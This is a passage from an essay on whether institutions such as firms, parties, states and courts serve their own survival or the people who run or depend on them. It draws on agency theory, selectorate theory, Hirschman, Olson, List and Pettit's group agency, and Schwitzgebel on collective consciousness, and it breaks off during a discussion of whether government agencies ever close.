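In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) treated this as a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to pursue your interests instead of their own. They divided its cost into three parts: what owners spend on watching and restraining managers, what managers spend on reassuring owners, and the loss that remains because neither effort works perfectly.

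Suppose a founder owns all of a company worth 10 million dollars. A private jet would cost the company 1 million but is worth only 300,000 to her, so she doesn't buy one. If she sells 90% of the shares and keeps running the company, her part of the cost drops to 100,000, so she buys the jet. Investors who expect this will value the company at 9 million and pay 8.1 million for their shares instead of 9 million. Including the 100,000 she loses on the shares she kept, the founder pays the full million for something she values at 300,000.

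She would have done better if she could have credibly promised not to buy the jet. Jensen and Meckling proved a general version of this result, which explains why managers sometimes hire auditors to check on themselves. But they doubted that perks were the most important conflict. A manager who owns little of a company gains little from finding it a profitable new line of business, and may avoid one because learning about it is hard work.

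Jensen and Meckling also called most organisations legal fictions that serve as a "nexus", or hub, for contracts among individuals. Kuipers counts a corporation's ability to sign contracts as a sign that it can act on its own behalf, whereas Jensen and Meckling treat the company's name on a contract as a legal device. They pointed out that people seldom think of the wheat market as a person but often make that mistake about organisations.

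The control view holds only where particular people can steer what an institution does, and the comparison with a market shows why there may be no such people. The price of wheat results from what thousands of buyers and sellers want, but none of them chooses it. If a firm's conduct comes about in the same way, it still results only from individual interests, but the firm may have no controller to serve.

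In 1976 Jensen and Meckling were fairly optimistic about companies with publicly traded shares, as ProMarket points out, but Jensen later became a prominent critic of them. His 1986 paper, *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, is about companies with more cash than they have good uses for. The owners would like the spare cash as dividends. Managers have reasons to keep it, because paying it out leaves them with fewer resources and less power. They would also have to ask investors for money the next time they wanted to build something, and investors would question their plans. So managers use the cash to make the firm larger than is good for its owners.

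Jensen's main example was the American oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. Companies kept spending heavily on exploration when the returns no longer justified it, and they bought businesses unrelated to oil. Mobil, for instance, bought the owner of a department store chain. Jensen's remedy was debt, because managers can put off a dividend but risk bankruptcy if they skip an interest payment.

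In a later article, *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems*, Jensen (1993) argued that companies' internal controls had dealt badly with slow growth and the need to close capacity. On his account, a company stays in a shrinking industry because its managers want to keep their positions, though its owners might be better off if it closed. The company can then look as if it wanted to survive.

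However, managers do not keep all the cash. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* describes a stock market in which most of the value lies in mature companies that are returning money to shareholders. Either managers care more about owners than Jensen feared, or owners have found ways to make them pay out the money. In both cases, the managers' control has limits, and "the people in control" may include some of the larger shareholders.

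### Parties and rulers

The German-born sociologist Robert Michels found much the same separation in political parties. In *Political Parties* (1911) he concentrated on socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, because they were so firmly committed to democracy. He reasoned that if a few leaders had taken over even these parties, other organisations were unlikely to avoid it.

A party's hundreds of thousands of members cannot all meet at short notice to decide whether to accept a compromise, so they elect people to decide for them. These officials work full time, learning the law and the procedures, looking after the money and running the party's newspapers, and they soon know far more than any member who might challenge them. Most members rarely come to meetings and are glad that somebody else does the work. A metalworker who has become a party official would have to go back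 to the factory if he lost his post, so he tries to keep it. He also grows wary of anything that might lead the government to ban the party.

Michels called this tendency the iron law of oligarchy. It explains why a revolutionary party might become cautious and put its own safety first, without assuming that the party itself wants anything. But "iron" overstates what seems to be a strong tendency that members can resist in favourable conditions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an American printers' union in which two internal parties regularly competed for office and replaced each other in power. They attributed this partly to conditions that few unions had, such as printers' busy shared social life and the small gap in status between members and leaders.

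For states, the most developed version of the control view is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that rulers want above all to stay in power. The *selectorate* is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support the ruler needs. This coalition may be close to half of the voters in a democracy, or a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

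The size of the coalition affects how a ruler spends money. Suppose a ruler has a billion dollars, which could pay for clean water worth 200 dollars to every citizen. If he needs only 100 supporters, he can instead give each of them 10 million dollars, which is worth far more to them than the water. If he needs 10 million supporters, the same billion comes to 100 dollars each, which is less than the water is worth to them. The fewer supporters a ruler needs, the more he gains by paying them privately, so a dictator and a democrat with the same character would spend the money differently.

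A ruler with a small coalition and a large selectorate can also keep much of the money himself. Suppose he needs 100 supporters out of 10,000 eligible people. A supporter who defects to a rival may expect only a one in a hundred chance of a place in the new coalition. Even if the rival promised to share out the whole billion, that chance would be worth only about 100,000 dollars. The ruler can keep his supporters loyal by paying each slightly more than that, or a little over 10 million dollars in all. This simple version leaves out the special rewards a rival might offer the people who bring him to power.

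Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors give the example of Leopold II, who was both king of the Belgians and personal ruler of the Congo Free State. In Belgium he needed ministers whom parliament would support, and his governments extended schooling and the vote. In the Congo he depended mainly on officials and a private army, whose men forced people to collect rubber by taking hostages and by mutilating and killing others. The example is useful because the ruler's character was the same in both places. But racism and distance also separated the Congolese from the Belgians, so the difference in treatment cannot be due only to the size of the coalition.

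Statistical comparisons have a similar problem, since democracies have courts, newspapers and rival parties as well as large coalitions. The political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the original tests had not properly separated coalition size from democracy, and that several of the main results disappeared when this was corrected. The logic about private payments may still be sound, but it is less clear how much of the difference between governments it explains.

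### When controllers lose their posts

A defender of the organism view can reply that an institution may control the people who run it, if they keep their posts only while they serve it. These people are as replaceable as anybody else. Apple's board removed Steve Jobs, parties drop leaders who lose elections, and generals depose rulers who are ruining the state.

Defenders of the control view reply that when an institution removes its leader, particular people do it, for their own reasons. Directors may own shares or fear for their reputations, members of parliament worry about their seats, and generals do not want to lose a war. It is usually possible to find out who voted or plotted against a leader and what they stood to gain.

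The people who control an institution can also stay in place after they have stopped being useful, and often do. Shleifer and Vishny, in *Management entrenchment*, describe chief executives who expand a company in directions that suit their own experience, so that any successor would run it less well. A railwayman running a railway with plenty of spare cash might spend it on the railway when the shareholders would do better with a dividend. If the institution were in control, we would not expect its managers to be able to protect themselves at its expense.

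This answer has a weakness, because almost every event benefits somebody, and supporters of the control view can always name that person as the real controller afterwards. They can test the view only if they say in advance who is in control, as Berle and Means did by looking at who held the shares. They also have to admit that a post shapes what its holder wants. Whoever becomes head of an agency will probably want it to continue, so the two views predict the same behaviour most of the time.

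This view and the superorganism view predict different outcomes when the people in control would do better without the institution. In December 1991 the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the Soviet Union. Ukraine's voters had just chosen independence by a large majority, so the leaders' ambitions were not the only cause. But each leader already headed a republic that would become an independent state. Mikhail Gorbachev, whose post would disappear with the union, tried to keep it together.

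## The view that institutions serve the people they depend on

On the dependence view, the need for other people's cooperation limits anyone who runs an institution. A ruler needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers. If these people can withhold what they supply, the ruler or manager has to give them a reason to supply it, such as pay, protection or a say in decisions. By 1991 the Soviet central government could no longer get the cooperation it needed, although Gorbachev was still in office. Several republics, including Russia, withheld taxes from it. When hardliners attempted a coup in August, commanders whose troops were supposed to storm the Russian parliament refused.

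On this view, an institution has to give the people it depends on a good enough reason to keep working for it. How much it must offer depends on what it would lose without them and how well they could do elsewhere. A surgeon who could move to a rival hospital gets better terms than a porter the hospital can replace within days. She gets them without controlling the hospital, and even if nobody there cares about her welfare. Selectorate theory is similar, but it counts only the supporters who keep a ruler in office. This view also covers people such as a miner who has no say in who rules but may still get decent food if the ruler badly needs ore.

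### Leaving and complaining

When an organisation gets worse, people can leave it or try to change it from within. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) calls these responses exit and voice. An employee who resigns or a customer who switches brands uses exit, while one who stays and complains uses voice.

People can restrain a ruler by leaving, even where there are no formal rules. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, gives the example of the Nambikuara of central Brazil, whom the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described in 1944. If a chief demanded too much, kept too many women for himself or could not find food in a bad season, families left for a band with a better chief.

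In eighteenth-century Europe, money could leave a country more easily than people could. Montesquieu thought that the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants move wealth abroad unseen, had forced rulers to govern more wisely because they could no longer simply seize that wealth. Adam Smith observed that a landowner is tied to one country, while an owner of capital can take it elsewhere if taxes become too heavy.

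Hirschman objected that by the 1970s, capital often left a country because its government planned to tax the privileges of the rich or spread the gains from growth more evenly. The mere threat of leaving, he argued, could make such reforms harder. So a government that serves the people it depends on may mostly serve those who can easily leave, to the detriment of those who can't.

Exit can also weaken voice, because the people who leave are often the ones who would have complained. Many socialists and reformers emigrated from Europe to America, and in Italy before the First World War, higher emigration went with a lower socialist vote. Hirschman suggests that these departures may have made it safer for governments to give the vote to those who stayed, but he does not test this.

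### War and taxes

*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) compares the rulers of early modern Europe to racketeers who charge people for protection from dangers that the racketeers partly create. Tilly argues that these rulers built states without intending to. They fought to overcome their rivals, and war required men, food and money. To get these from the people they ruled, they needed tax offices, courts and police.

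No monarch of anything larger than a small city-state had enough soldiers to govern by force alone, or could pay enough officials to reach every subject. Monarchs relied on local lords, whose cooperation they bought with tax exemptions and honours, and on merchants who lent them money. In 1522 Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris for a war. The Crown later failed to pay what it owed on such loans, which helped turn wealthy Parisians against it in the civil wars of the mid-seventeenth century. Where ordinary people resisted hard enough, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies, which then limited what rulers could do.

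Tilly admits that the essay offers "no evidence worthy of the name", so it is better read as an interpretation of European history than as a test of the dependence view. Such bargaining also did not always lighten people's burdens. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income, almost three times the French level, even though Britain had a much stronger parliament. People may be willing to pay more when they have a say in how the government spends the money. But Britain's parliament mainly represented men of property, and ordinary consumers helped pay the customs and excise duties that raised much of the money.

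### The bandit who stays

The economist Mancur Olson thought that even a ruler who bargains with nobody has a reason to look after his subjects. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) describes Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but also defeated the army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, since the next bandit will get whatever he leaves, so villagers soon have little reason to produce much. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out does better by taking only part of what they produce each year. He also benefits from preventing murder and mending the roads, because richer subjects pay more tax. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters his cattle, an image similar to the dairy cows in Kuipers's account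 of corporations.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned this into mathematics. A simple version shows how a ruler's dependence on other people's work limits what he takes. Suppose that people work less as the tax rate *t* rises, so that their total income is 100(1 − t). A ruler who lives on taxes alone receives:

100t(1 − t) = 100(t − t²)

This is largest where 1 − 2t = 0, so he chooses a rate of 50%. At a higher rate, people would work so much less that he would collect less.

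Now suppose that a majority rules, earns 40% of all income and keeps the tax revenue for itself. It receives the tax plus what is left of its own earnings:

100t(1 − t) + 0.4 × 100(1 − t)² = 100(0.4 + 0.2t − 0.6t²)

This is largest where 0.2 − 1.2t = 0, so the majority chooses a rate of one sixth, or about 17%.

| | No tax | Majority's choice (17%) | Lone ruler's choice (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 83.3 | 50 |
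| Tax revenue | 0 | 13.9 | 25 |
| Majority's total, if it keeps the tax | 40 | 41.7 | 35 |
| Left for everyone else | 60 | 41.7 | 15 |

The majority is as greedy as the lone ruler, but it sets a lower tax because high taxes also reduce its own earnings. Workers who own their firm may have a similar reason for restraint. If the majority earned at least half of all income, any such tax would cost it more than it gained, so it would take nothing from the others. McGuire and Olson call such a majority "super-encompassing".

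The lone ruler also pays for some public works. He gets half of any extra income, so he keeps spending on roads as long as another dollar adds at least two dollars to what people earn. His subjects would want more roads than that, since a road is worth building if it adds more to income than it costs.

Residents might hope to build the missing roads through a council of their own. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, show why even a council run entirely for its residents would build nothing while the ruler taxes them this heavily. In the example, an extra dollar of local tax would cost residents two dollars, one in tax and one in lost take-home pay. A road built with that dollar would add two dollars to their income, but the ruler would take one, so they would give up two dollars to get one back.

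McGuire (2015) points out in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* that this kind of model leaves out the costs of staying in power and collecting tax, as well as quarrels within the government. It also assumes that the ruler expects to rule indefinitely. Olson considers this assumption too optimistic. A ruler who expects to last only a year behaves like a roving bandit again, because he gains by seizing any property worth more than the tax it would yield in that year.

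The ruler might also want something other than money. *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives Stalin and Mao as examples of settled rulers who did not behave like profit-maximisers. Olson could answer that dictators mostly want armies and territory, which cost money, and that Stalin's methods gave the state a larger share of what people produced than any earlier regime had taken. This answers part of the objection, but famines under both men killed millions of the people whose work they lived on, and a ruler seeking revenue would have had reason to keep those people alive.

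### Forced cooperation

The formula for income assumes that people can respond to high taxes by working less. A ruler who can force them to work does not face the same limit on taxes. Slave owners need their slaves, and armies usually conscript men when they need them most, so need alone does not guarantee good treatment.

An institution may even coerce people because it needs them. Hirschman cites an argument that the ethnologist H. J. Nieboer made in 1900 and the economist Evsey Domar developed in 1970. Where good land is free for the taking, a labourer can leave his landlord and farm for himself. To keep him, the landlord would have to pay about what he could earn on his own farm, which leaves little or no profit. The landlord therefore has a reason to stop people from leaving. Hirschman adds that free land also helped some peoples to live without any state, so its effect depends on other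 conditions, presumably including whether anybody has enough armed men to bring back those who leave.

Europe after the Black Death supports this caution. The plague made labour scarce across much of the continent. Serfdom mostly faded in the west over the next two centuries, but in much of the east landlords later bound peasants more tightly to the land.

Hirschman's comparison of Ireland and East Germany in the 1950s is a still clearer case, because both governments thought emigration threatened the country. Ireland was losing about 15 of every 1,000 residents a year in the late 1950s, and in 1958 its politicians accepted without opposition a plan to persuade people to stay by developing the economy. Emigration then fell, though Hirschman is unsure whether the plan was the cause, since jobs in Britain were also becoming scarcer. East Germany instead built the Berlin Wall in 1961. The dependence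 view explains why both governments acted, but not why they acted so differently. They differed partly because Irish voters could remove their government.

Geography sometimes prevents people from leaving. Olson notes that the earliest states arose mainly where deserts, mountains or coasts surrounded the farmland, so a defeated tribe had nowhere to go. Revolt is difficult too, because would-be rebels have the same problem as small shareholders and also risk their lives. A ruler may need his subjects as a group but still be able to do without any one of them. The same is true of a company and its employees, unless the employees can act together.

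Defenders of the dependence view reply that coercion uses up resources. According to Olson, hunting bands almost never kept slaves because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. But this reply is weaker when captives can produce more, as they could among farming peoples, where slavery was common. Most economic historians think slavery was still profitable in the American South when the Civil War began.

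A better reply is that coercion works poorly when those in charge need information that only their workers have. An overseer can weigh the cotton that a slave has picked, but he can't easily tell whether an engineer is doing her best or has noticed a flaw in the design. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that punishment produces effort but not care, which would explain why owners often gave skilled slaves rewards or a chance of freedom. Frightened people also keep bad news to themselves. A government that prevents people from both leaving and complaining loses two of its best ways to learn that something is wrong. Olson thinks that the Soviet system came to depend unusually heavily on its managers, and that this eventually destroyed it.

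Conscription may also fit Tilly's account of rulers who take what they need and then have to make concessions. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1918, although the war was not the only cause of that reform.

These replies support a narrower version of the view. Institutions have reason to serve the people they need when doing so takes fewer resources than coercing them, which is more likely when the work requires skill or when people can leave or organise. Being useful gives little protection to an unskilled worker who cannot leave the country.

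### When the need falls

Unlike the other views, this narrower version still predicts that an institution will treat a group of people worse when it comes to need them less, even if its leaders and formal rules stay the same.

Suppose the ruler who takes 50% in tax is considering a school that costs 10 million dollars and would raise people's incomes by 30 million. He would collect 15 million of that, so he builds it. Now suppose instead that his character, the law and the tax rate are the same, but machines have taken over much of the work that the school would prepare people for, so the school would raise incomes by only 15 million. He would collect 7.5 million, so he doesn't build it, although it would still be worth more to the country than it costs.

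On the control view, an institution's treatment of people would change mainly when different people take charge or those in charge change their goals. On the group-agent view, somebody would have to change the institution's design. The organism view is harder to separate from the dependence view, since Kuipers also expects an institution to neglect people who do little for its survival. The two views differ when survival is not at stake. The ruler in the example gives up the school because he no longer gains from it, though his state would be safe either way.

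Income from elsewhere has a less obvious effect. If the ruler in the example received a fortune from abroad before the machines arrived, he would still build the school, because it would still bring him a profit of 5 million. But the fortune would weaken his people's bargaining position, because he would have less to fear from a threat to withhold taxes. Tilly describes something similar in the twentieth century. Earlier European states had to pay for war-making themselves, but states that got their arms from the United States or the Soviet Union could neglect it and still survive. Oil revenue might similarly make a government less dependent on its people, and AI that could do their work might go further by reducing what they have to bargain with.

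To test the prediction, researchers would have to measure how much an institution needs people before looking at how it treats them. Otherwise a defender of the view could always say that anyone the institution treated well must have been useful to it. Researchers would also have to establish the order of events, because people who lose their bargaining power may lose their formal rights soon afterwards, and the loss of rights could then look like the cause of the bad treatment.

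## The view that institutions are agents whose goals depend on their design

Formal rules can protect people from those in charge. On the group-agent view, an institution's decision-making rules can also commit it to opinions and goals that most of its members reject. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit wrote the best-known defence of this view, *Group agency* (2011). They argue that some groups are agents over and above their members, and that there is nothing mysterious about this. Like Kuipers, they have a fairly undemanding idea of an agent, as something that forms a picture of its surroundings, has aims and acts on both. Their main argument comes from voting.

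### Three judges and a contract

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder owes damages. Under the law, she is liable if she had a valid contract and broke it, and otherwise she is not.

| | Valid contract? | Did she break it? | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the three majority views contradict one another. Legal scholars knew this as the doctrinal paradox. Pettit thinks it can arise in any group that gives reasons for its decisions, and he calls it the discursive dilemma. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, he asks whether such a group should vote on the conclusion, or vote on the premises and accept the conclusion that follows from them. If the judges vote on the conclusion, the builder pays nothing, although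 the court's majority views on the contract imply that she should pay. If they vote on the premises, she has to pay, although two of the three judges think she should not.

The court cannot escape by finding a cleverer voting rule. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of the following requirements:

- It works whatever consistent opinions the members hold.
- It gives every member's vote the same weight.
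- It applies the same test to every statement, looking only at the votes on that statement.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of answers.

The table shows why. "The contract was valid", "she broke it" and "she is not liable" each have two votes out of three, so the rule must treat them alike. If two votes are enough, the court accepts all three and contradicts itself. If two votes are not enough, the court rejects all three, and holds her liable for breach while also holding that the contract was invalid and that she did not break it.

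The court could let one judge decide everything, or leave a question unanswered. Otherwise it has to change one of its majority answers by holding her liable, denying that the contract was valid, or denying that she broke it. Two of the three judges reject each of these options. So a group that must answer every question consistently will sometimes have to adopt a view that most of its members reject.

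A group that makes promises over time faces the same pressure. Pettit imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to cut its other spending. A third of the members support the cuts to pay for defence. Another third never wanted the extra defence spending, and the rest wanted higher taxes, so two thirds vote against the cuts. The party has now made three promises that it can't keep together. If it wants voters to believe the first two, it has to make cuts that most of its members oppose.

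The dilemma can also arise when any of several grounds is enough for a conclusion. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit describes a defendant who should get a retrial if the first court used inadmissible evidence or if somebody forced him to confess. One judge finds only the first fault, another finds only the second, and the third finds neither. Two judges favour a retrial, but a court that votes separately on each ground will refuse it.

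Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells another of Pettit's cases, in which three employees decide whether to give up some of their pay. Each will agree only if the proposal meets three conditions, and each thinks it fails a different one. So two of the three think the proposal meets any given condition, but all three oppose the sacrifice. If they vote on the conditions separately, they end up with a pay cut that none of them wanted. The voting rule causes this loss, though an outsider might suspect that somebody had pocketed the money or that the firm was protecting itself.

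### From judgments to interests

The builder's case shows only that a group's judgment on a question can differ from that of most of its members. It is not evidence that the court has interests, because the court is no better or worse off whichever way it rules. The judges may all accept the ruling for their own reasons, such as wanting lawyers to be able to predict what the court will do. They could also change the procedure if they came to dislike its results.

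Members can regain control without changing the procedure. Judge B, who is sure that the builder should not pay, could vote against her own belief and say that the contract was invalid. The court would then find the contract invalid by two votes to one, and she would get the ruling she wants even though the court votes on the premises. An observer who treated the court as a single mind would not see that her insincere vote produced the ruling.

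*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes a first attempt to test the idea on real decisions. Later judges use a court's reasoning as a guide. If the court has a mind of its own, a premise in that reasoning should guide them just as strongly whether a minority or a majority of its members supported it. The test found no such gap between the court's attitudes and those of its members. This is a reason to doubt that the dilemma proves groups have minds, at least for courts, where judges can publish their disagreements. A company's staff seldom publish theirs, so outsiders may treat its official position as its only one.

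### What makes an act the company's own

The American philosopher Peter French had made a different argument for corporate agency in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He held that every company has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of posts that settles who may decide what and a set of rules, including the company's basic policies, for recognising a decision as the company's. When people in the right posts follow these rules, the resulting act is the company's, done for the company's own reasons.

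French's example was Gulf Oil joining a uranium cartel. If one executive voted to join because somebody had bribed him, he is to blame for taking the bribe, but the company's reason for joining is the corporate policy that the decision carried out. French concluded that people can hold the company responsible separately from the executive.

French's account depends on companies deciding in the way their organization charts and policies describe, and often they do not. A company may have a written policy against fixing prices and a sales department that everybody expects to fix them. French could answer that the real policy is the one people follow, but then somebody has to work out that policy from how the staff behave.

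Pettit uses a British disaster to show why a company's organisation can matter more than any one person's fault. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain had no light on the bridge to warn him, although captains had asked the company for one. The prosecution of the company for manslaughter collapsed in 1990, because under English law at the time a company could be guilty only if someone senior enough to represent it was also guilty. Parliament changed this in 2007, so a company can now be guilty because of how its senior managers ran or organised its work.

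Individualists reply that they can explain all this without adding an agent to the people involved. Ludwig (2017), in *From plural to institutional agency*, argues that the agency of individuals is enough to account for everything that companies and nation states do. In a review with the same title, Bratman explains that Ludwig wants to show how institutional action extends ordinary shared action, such as two people painting a house together, which involves no third agent. Similarly, a company signs a lease when a director signs it and other people accept that whoever holds her post may sign for the company. On this account, "the court held the builder liable" means that three people voted on two questions, and that they and others accept a rule for turning those votes into a ruling.

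This seems right about what the words mean, but List and Pettit can accept much of it. List says in *Group agency and social ontology* that group agency has "individualistic" foundations, but that social scientists still often need to attribute beliefs and aims to groups. Both sides can also agree that in the builder's case, changing the voting rule would reverse the ruling, but replacing Judge B with somebody of the same opinions would not. The pay case is harder for the control view, because the employees are in control and none of them wants the result.

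### Institutions that are meant to end

A group can be an agent without trying to survive. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) lists what a group needs to be an agent. It must act flexibly as its goals require, and its members must knowingly, though not always willingly, go along with a voice that speaks for the group. That voice can be a spokesperson's or one the members construct, for instance by voting. The group can then make commitments and keep them. Survival is not on the list, although a group that has closed can't keep its promises. Most goals therefore give a group some reason to last, but only until it meets the goal or another body could do the job better.

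Some institutions plan their own closure. Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation created by the businessman Chuck Feeney, decided in the early 2000s to give away everything it had. It made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, after spending about $8 billion. If its main goal had been to survive, it could have spent only its investment income, as many foundations do.

The United Nations tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia opened in 1993, planned to finish by 2010 and closed at the end of 2017. Its purpose explains much of the delay. Serbia did not arrest two of the main suspects, Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić, until 2008 and 2011, and closing on time would have meant leaving their trials to somebody else. But from the dates alone, an outsider could not tell whether the tribunal stayed open to finish its work or to preserve itself.

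A sunset clause is a legal provision that ends a law or an institution on a set date unless legislators renew it. In 1791 Congress gave the first Bank of the United States a twenty-year charter. The bank asked for a renewal, but in 1811 it lost by one vote in each chamber and had to close. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies, and Texas followed a year later. Under these laws an agency needs a vote to continue, so its opponents no longer have to win a vote to end it.

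Even with the clause, the bank and its shareholders wanted it to continue, but Congress could end it by not renewing its charter. So design can affect an institution's survival either by changing its goals or by letting outsiders decide whether it continues. The second method does not require insiders to cooperate, but it fails if the institution can win over the people who vote on its renewal.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline fares and routes, originally had no end date. Its chairman in 1977 and 1978, the economist Alfred Kahn, campaigned to deregulate the industry. In 1978 Congress passed a deregulation law that also scheduled the board's abolition, and the board closed at the start of 1985. Niskanen's model of budget-seeking officials would not have predicted Kahn's campaign. The board's design does not explain it very well either. The person in charge mattered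 a great deal, since earlier chairmen had wanted to keep regulating under much the same rules.

Design may also explain why so many companies seem built to last. In the early nineteenth century, American states often gave companies charters that expired after a few decades. Today a company usually exists indefinitely unless its founders choose an end date. A company that lasts a century may therefore be following a legal default that its founders never considered. Selection adds to the impression that institutions are built to last, because most of those with an end date are already gone.

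### Could an institution's survival matter for its own sake?

Spencer thought that society exists for its members because only they can feel. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel challenges that premise in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). Materialists think that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is arranged, not because they have souls. Schwitzgebel argues that if materialists apply their own standards consistently, they should probably conclude that the United States also has a stream of experience, separate from those of its residents.

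He begins with two imaginary species. One is a squid-like animal that can detach its thousand limbs and send them across the sea while they keep thinking together through light signals. The other looks like a woolly mammoth and talks like a person, but has ten million insects in its head and hump instead of neurons. If these creatures discussed poetry and described their feelings, a materialist would have little reason to deny that they were conscious. If they are conscious, then a conscious being can consist of scattered parts, and those parts can be animals. Most materialists also think that rabbits are conscious, so a conscious being need not be very intelligent.

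Schwitzgebel then compares the United States with a brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ in all. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. Much of what they see is the work of other people. If one three-hundredth of that stimulation counts as information passing between people, the number of connections is:

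3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴

The choice of one three-hundredth is rather convenient. He accepts that the quantity of information is not enough, since a huge download would not be conscious. But he thinks the country also uses information to pursue goals and monitor itself. Its army goes around mountains, its Census Bureau counts its people, and its State Department announces its position to other countries. He calls it "flexibly self-protecting and self-preserving", citing the responses to al-Qaeda's attack on New York.

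Someone who holds the control view would say that particular politicians and generals chose those responses. Schwitzgebel answers that this leaves open whether a country is conscious. Many philosophers believe that a person's experience is nothing more than brain activity, and few of them conclude that the person has no experience. So even if Ludwig is right that institutional action reduces to what individuals do, a materialist could not use this alone to show that a country feels nothing.

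Several objections use a general rule to deny that the United States is conscious. The philosopher Hilary Putnam stipulated that nothing capable of pain has parts that can feel pain separately. Schwitzgebel, following Ned Block, replies that tiny conscious creatures might take over the work of your neurons. Under Putnam's rule, you would then stop being conscious, even if you behaved and described your feelings exactly as before.

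The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi holds that when one system is inside another, only the level that integrates the most information is conscious. Schwitzgebel points out that, on this view, a large enough election with enough questions on the ballot might make every voter unconscious, and that a single postal vote could be enough to cause this.

Andy Clark suggested that consciousness needs very fast, synchronised signals like those in the brain. This requirement would exclude the United States, but it would also exclude a planet-sized alien that thought slowly and otherwise seemed much like us. Fred Dretske objected that a country's statements have meaning only because conscious people give it to them, as they do with the marks on a thermometer. Schwitzgebel replied that citizens are parts of the country, whereas a thermometer's users are outside it.

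David Chalmers raised the most promising objection, without endorsing it, which is that a country's intelligent behaviour may come mainly from the intelligent people in it and only slightly from how they are connected. If two people sat inside a robot and discussed what it should do next, the robot might behave very intelligently, but there would be little reason to credit it with a third mind. Schwitzgebel replies that hundreds of millions of people exchange far more information than two do, and that a rabbit's brain also leaves much of its work to specialised parts. But a rabbit's visual system could not live as a rabbit on its own, whereas an intelligence analyst already has a complete mind before she joins an agency. The objection therefore still has some force, and Schwitzgebel allows that a materialist might develop it into a proper criterion.

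The philosopher François Kammerer proposed another principle in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Schwitzgebel replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that he doubts the principle would rule out consciousness in every existing group of people. He also objects that it seems ad hoc and makes a group's consciousness depend on the internal structure of its members.

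Schwitzgebel does not claim to have shown that the United States is conscious. In *New Paper in Draft* (2012), he left open whether readers should accept that conclusion, give up materialism, or distrust this style of metaphysics. He also asks whether ExxonMobil would be conscious and whether such entities would have rights, and says he does not know.

Even a conscious country would not automatically have a claim to go on existing. Its experience might be too faint to matter much, or include nothing it would mind losing. If it did have such a claim, somebody would still have to weigh it against the claims of several hundred million people, who are much more certain to have feelings.

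List and Pettit regard some institutions as real agents but give them less moral standing than human beings. According to *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012), their main moral conclusion is that the law ought to grant such groups rights and responsibilities. They think these rights should extend only as far as they serve individuals. A company may own property and sue people who break contracts with it, because this lets people pool their money and plan ahead. It has no right to vote, and nobody has to keep it open for its own sake.

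Critics doubt that institutions can be agents without having moral standing of their own, since being an agent seems to be part of what gives people theirs. List and Pettit can reply that an agent need not be able to suffer, and that the court in the builder's case, for example, would not suffer if a new court took over its work. On their view, any objection to closing an institution must be based on how the closure affects people, such as employees who lose their jobs or citizens who lose its protection.

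## Do institutions put their own survival first?

People close institutions often enough to test the four views against one another.

| View | An institution ends when | It changes purpose when | It accepts closure when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organism | something stronger destroys it, or it runs out of resources | the old purpose no longer keeps it going | hardly ever |
| Control | the people in charge gain by ending it, or their opponents take over | the people in charge want something else | they have somewhere better to go |
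| Dependence | the people it needs withdraw their money, work or consent | those people want something else from it | nobody is left who will support it |
| Group-agent | its rules or goals require it | its rules allow it | it has finished its task and nothing in its design tells it to find another |

All four views predict that a charity will close if it loses its donors, so the most useful cases for comparing them are institutions that closed when they could have carried on, or that carried on after their purpose had gone. When the organism view relies on selection, it also predicts that if fragile institutions close first, the older ones that remain should be more durable, as in the survivor calculation.

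### Government agencies

Political scientists long assumed that government agencies hardly ever close. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) was among the first studies to check. The study found that of 175 organisations in American executive departments in 1923, 148 (85%) were still there in 1973, after a depression and a world war.

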